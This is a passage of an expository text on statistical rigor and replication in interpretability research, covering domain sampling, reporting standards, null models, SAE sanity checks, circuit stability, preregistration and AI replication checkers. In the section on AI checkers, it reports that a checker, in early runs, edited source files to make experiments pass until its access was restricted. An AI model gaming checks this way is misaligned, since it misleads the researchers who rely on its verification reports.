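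A difference between domains means little unless it is larger than the difference between repeated samples from one domain. In their study of feature explanations, van der Ben and colleagues found that the average simulation score for Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 on code to 0.71 on the Pile. Repeated samples from the Pile alone differed by far more, so this gap is weak evidence of a domain effect.

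The second domain needs its own pilot, because its texts may vary more. If the standard deviation between documents is 0.16 instead of 0.08, an interval of ±0.01 requires 984 documents instead of 246.

Two domains can show that a number depends on the kind of text, but they can't establish its average across all kinds. Suppose the average L0 varies between domains with a standard deviation of 5, and a researcher estimates both the overall average and this spread from the sampled domains. With two domains, the 95% interval for the overall average is typically about ±45, however many documents each contains. With ten, it is about ±3.6.

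## What should a paper report, and what should count as a replication?

Since 2001, biologists have had a minimum reporting standard for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Interpretability has no equivalent. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared guidelines and illustrates the need with two peer-reviewed papers that reached opposite conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made the results incomparable.

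### What a reader needs

For a number computed from activations, the minimum is fairly short:

| What to report | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| The texts, or the dataset version, document IDs and cutting rule | Others can rebuild the probe set |
| The number of documents and of tokens | The token count alone exaggerates the sample |
| Model version, tokenizer, special tokens and excluded positions | A single position can dominate the variance |
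| The exact formula, including thresholds and the order of averaging | Different formulas share a name |
| How the researchers chose the layer or feature, and on which texts | Choosing and measuring on the same texts inflates the score |
| An interval from resampling documents | Readers can judge the sampling error |
| The same number for a null baseline | Zero is often the wrong comparison |
| The result on a second domain | The number may describe only one kind of text |

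Whether an effect appears at all can depend on the formula used to measure it. Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of a study that claims to have found the components a medical model uses to label a case "urgent". The study measures only the probability of that label. Suppose restoring a component raises the probabilities of both "urgent" and "not urgent" from 0.2 to 0.3. The component looks important by the study's measure, but it doesn't favour either answer.

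A paper should also state what its intervals cover. Shi and colleagues compared language models with 17 vision models on one draw of 1,024 inputs. They state that their intervals cover the choice of vision models and the random shuffles used for calibration, but not the draw of inputs. A reader who saw only "95% interval" could easily assume that it covered the inputs too.

If copyright prevents researchers from publishing the texts, they can still publish enough data for readers to check the statistics. For an average such as L0, one number per document is enough to recompute the interval. For CKA with one token from each of 1,000 documents, the uncentered Gram matrix for a layer is about 4 megabytes. With these matrices for every layer, a reader could compute ordinary and debiased CKA, remove the tokens with the largest activations, or resample the documents.

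### A bare claim, rewritten

Take the claim "the model has three stages". Here is how it might look with these details. The model and all the numbers are invented:

> We took the last token of one random word from each of 2,000 English Wikipedia articles, choosing words between token positions 100 and 500. The article IDs are in our repository. We computed debiased CKA between every pair of the model's 32 layers and placed a boundary wherever the transition score exceeded twice its median, a rule we fixed in advance. This gave three stages, with boundaries after layers 5 and 26. We found three stages in 91 of 100 random halves of the articles. The first boundary moved by at most one layer, while the second ranged from layer 22 to 28. Removing the 1% of tokens with the largest activations didn't change the number of stages. In 200 simulations of smooth drift, the rule gave three or more stages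 6 times. On 2,000 Python files, it gave only two stages in 84 of 100 halves, because the later boundary disappeared.

The longer version supports the narrower claim that the model has an early boundary on both kinds of text and a later one, at an uncertain position, on Wikipedia. Another team could test each part of this claim separately.

### The dead salmon and the choice of null model

The simulations of smooth drift in this example are a null model, a system that lacks the property in question but goes through the same analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains why such comparisons are necessary. In the 2009 study that its title refers to, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number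 of tests. At the 0.1% level, 10,000 tests will produce about ten false positives.

A correction for multiple comparisons solves that problem, but *Dead Salmons* describes a harder one. A probing classifier can tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance using the activations of a language model with random weights. This needn't be a fluke, because a random network still gives each word its own vector, and the classifier can learn which vectors tend to occur in positive reviews. More text would only confirm that the classifier works, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned something about sentiment.

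The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on *B* null models, such as copies of the network with new random weights, and compute

*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

In the invented example, this gives (1 + 6)/201, or 3.5%.

*Dead Salmons* tries the test on three probing tasks, with 20 random copies each, and only some of the findings pass. For sentiment, every layer of BERT was far better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the copies. For the latitude and longitude of places, the copies kept Pythia-160M's trained word vectors and randomized everything after them, and the last layers of the trained model still did clearly better.

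With 20 null models, however, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 4.8%. If even one random copy matches the real model, *p* rises to 9.5%, so the negative results are weak evidence that training made no difference. The positive results wouldn't remain significant after a simple correction for testing 12 layers, which requires a *p* below 0.42% and therefore at least 239 null models.

The null model also has to fit the claim. Random weights test whether training mattered, and random layers on top of trained word vectors test whether the trained layers add anything to those vectors. The paper also suggests rotating the activations randomly, which takes very little compute. But a rotation preserves every distance and angle, so CKA, the participation ratio and the accuracy of a linear probing classifier would barely change. It can only test claims about particular neurons or other fixed directions.

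Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built null models for SAEs by fixing some of their weights at random values or keeping them close to those values during training. On real activations, these did nearly as well as fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
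| Finding concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the null models is less random than it sounds, though, because it only requires each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A feature can then still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any direction the SAE is trained to find. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these features could have learned a lot.

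Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment doesn't have this weakness. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features that differed widely in how often they fired. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and almost all of those were among the most frequent. A high share of variance explained is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, even if that share is measured precisely.

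### A minimum for stable circuits

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers repeat a circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and call the circuit stable if the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits is above 0.8. They propose this because small changes in edge scores can produce a different circuit. Researchers could still publish a circuit below this threshold, but with a warning about its structure.

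Méloux and colleagues suggest the 0.8 threshold tentatively and don't derive it. A fixed threshold is a problem because the index depends on circuit size. If a search keeps a random fraction *f* of a large model's edges each time, the index will be about *f*/(2 − *f*). Keeping 90% of edges at random gives 0.82, which passes, while keeping 1% gives 0.005. An index of 0.6 would therefore be below chance for circuits with 90% of the edges and far above chance for circuits with 1%, so researchers should also report the value for random circuits of the same size. The index also counts every edge equally, so it can miss a stable core of important edges when the less important ones keep changing, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

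They also recommend reporting how much the circuit's error rate varies, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio favours circuits with a high average error, because dividing by a larger mean gives a smaller number. A circuit that disagrees with the model on 50% of prompts, with a standard deviation of 5 points, has a ratio of 0.1, while one that disagrees on 5%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, has a ratio of 0.2. The plain standard deviation, reported next to the average error, is easier to interpret.

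Stability alone isn't enough, because a search that ignores the prompts and always returns the same edges has a perfect index of 1.

### Two predictions that failed

Preregistration means recording a prediction, and what would count against it, before seeing the data. An informal 2026 study of small transformers shows how this can help. The experimenter hypothesized that a model's residual stream contains a feature only if the model needs it to predict the next token.

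One test used paths through mazes, where the next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the model shouldn't need to remember where the path started. Before training the model, the experimenter published a prediction that a probing classifier's accuracy at identifying the starting cell would be at most 0.10 higher than for an untrained model. The accuracy was 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the untrained model, so the prediction failed.

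Because an accuracy of 0.20 exceeded the threshold, the experimenter revised the hypothesis to add that attention also carries information from the input forward, whether or not the model needs it. Without the threshold, the experimenter could easily have called the result "mostly absent" and kept the original hypothesis. The revision led to the prediction that, on web server logs, the model would retain the size of a session's first request but not a running count of large responses. The model did retain the request size, but it also retained the count, with a gap of 0.29. The gap was still 0.22 after the experimenter controlled for position in the session, above the limit of 0.10.

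The record shows that the experimenter changed the hypothesis after the first failure and that the revised version also partly failed. But a record doesn't guarantee a good experiment. The plan didn't include the control for position. In both tests, the experimenter checked only how well the models predicted tokens overall, not whether their next steps were valid, so it's unclear how well they had learned the tasks.

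Some papers now keep detailed records of this kind. Shi and colleagues list every preregistered prediction with its outcome, and if a clear trend misses its threshold, they report both the miss and the size of the trend. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) has a separate category for predictions that couldn't be scored because a validity check failed. It also reserves three unevaluated training runs for a later replication. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automatic scores for feature explanations, lists the analyses that its authors didn't preregister.

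Readers also need to know who kept the preregistration. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, notes that its preregistrations are local files with timestamps and hashes (digital fingerprints), and that no third party registered them. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not when that was. A public repository or an independent registry provides better evidence of the date.

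For a number such as L0 or a stage count, the most useful things to fix in advance are the population of texts, the formula, the rule for choosing layers and how narrow the interval must be before researchers stop adding documents. Preregistration alone doesn't ensure that the probe set is large enough, however, because researchers can preregister a study of 20 articles.

### Four kinds of replication

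Researchers use the word "replication" for very different tests. Lan and colleagues use it for repeating exactly the same study and "reproduction" for repeating it under different conditions, while many other scientists use the two words the other way round. It is clearer to say what changed:

| What changes | What a failure suggests | What a success leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing: same code, same texts | A bug, a missing file or an undisclosed choice | Whether other texts would give the same number |
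| New texts from the same population | Sampling error, or selection on the original texts | Whether the number holds for other kinds of text |
| A new domain | The number depends on the kind of text | Whether it holds for other models |
| A new model | The finding is specific to the first model, or the method needs new settings | Whether it holds for models that differ more |

Rerunning the code is a weak test of a finding, since even a number from 20 texts will come out the same if the texts don't change. But it should come first, because a different number from new data is hard to interpret if the original number can't be reproduced from the original data.

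Some difference is normal when a replication uses new texts. Even if both teams did everything right and used samples of the same size, the second estimate will fall outside the first one's 95% interval about 17% of the time, because both have sampling error. The better test is whether the difference between the estimates exceeds its own margin of error. If one team reports an L0 of 60 ± 2 and the other reports 62.5 ± 2, the second value is outside the first interval, but the results are compatible because the difference of 2.5 is smaller than its margin of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. A second result of 65 ± 2 would not be compatible with the first, because the difference would be 5.

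A failure on a new domain contradicts the original paper only if the paper claimed its number holds more generally. Failures on new models are the hardest to interpret because the method may need different settings, as with the layer in the introspection experiment on Llama. A replication should therefore include a positive control, something the method ought to find in the new model if it works there at all. If the method finds the control but not the original effect, the failure is much stronger evidence about the model.

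### What an AI checker can verify

The quickest kind of replication may soon be routine. The AI checker that Bai and colleagues built usually took less than half an hour to check research by AI systems and about an hour to check research by people. Human experts using the same checklist took 2.2 hours on average. The checker agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time when it could run the code, but only about 45% of the time when it could only read the report or read the code without running it.

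A checker with access to the code can tell whether it runs, produces the reported numbers and does what the paper describes. In one project, a human expert criticised an unexplained switch to GPT-2 Medium. The checker found that the code switched models only if the first one failed to load.

The checker was less reliable when it had to judge what a number meant. In another project, a report gave a neuron's average effect as +0.13. The checker missed that this figure came from a single translation task and not from the full set, but the experts noticed. When it tested findings on new models, it sometimes checked only a loose version of the finding, such as whether early layers play a similar role, which the experts considered insufficient. In early runs, it edited source files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

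Rerunning an experiment can't show that its probe set represents the population in the claim, or that its null model is the right one. AI systems given only the claim, as in *Mechanist*, have to design their own test, which can reveal that a finding depends on the original method. But if the results disagree, someone still has to work out which test was better.

### Objections to stricter norms

There are reasonable objections to stricter standards for reporting and replication. Many interpretability researchers work alone or in small teams, and the field has made progress partly by being informal.

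A few texts can show that something exists. If an SAE feature fires on one French sentence, that shows it can fire on French and refutes any claim that it never does. But it doesn't show how often the feature fires on French, or that it fires only on French. Existence claims that come from a search also need a null model, because for almost any property, a search through enough directions will find one that seems to track it.

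A strong intervention can be convincing on a few prompts. If swapping two vectors makes a model answer "Rugby" instead of "Soccer" on five prompts out of five, and equally large random vectors never do, chance isn't a plausible explanation. The 95% lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/5), or 55%, provided the researcher didn't pick the prompts after seeing the results. Such a result supports the claim that the vectors can change the answer on prompts of that kind. It doesn't show that the swap works with other wordings, or that the model normally relies only on these vectors.

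Exploration needs to be fast, and *Dead Salmons* explicitly exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. A researcher exploring ideas can reasonably look at one heatmap of 30 prompts and move on. The exemption ends when the heatmap becomes evidence for a published claim. Some of the checks then take little compute, since a bootstrap can often reuse saved activations and a shuffled baseline requires no training. Training null models takes much more. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training a null version alongside each one doubles the GPU time.

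Researchers can also game fixed thresholds, for example by keeping more edges to raise a circuit's Jaccard index or using a narrower set of texts to make a stage count more stable. Lan and colleagues worry that passing a checklist could give a false sense of rigor. They built a tool in which a language model checks a written explanation of a circuit against ten criteria. An example explanation of the circuit for indirect object identification met eight of them. But the tool judges only whether the text presents evidence, so an explanation could meet a criterion by describing a test that nobody ran. The risk of gaming is a good argument against using 0.8 as a condition for publication, but not against reporting the index along with the circuit's size and the texts behind it.

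Lan and colleagues also discuss two objections about timing. One is that the field is too young for standards, and they reply that researchers can start with drafts and refine them over time. The other is that techniques change too fast, and they reply that general approaches such as intervening on activations are unlikely to disappear. Both objections are stronger against thresholds, which depend on today's methods, than against reporting requirements. Readers will still need to know which texts the researchers used, and how many, whatever methods replace SAEs and circuit searches.
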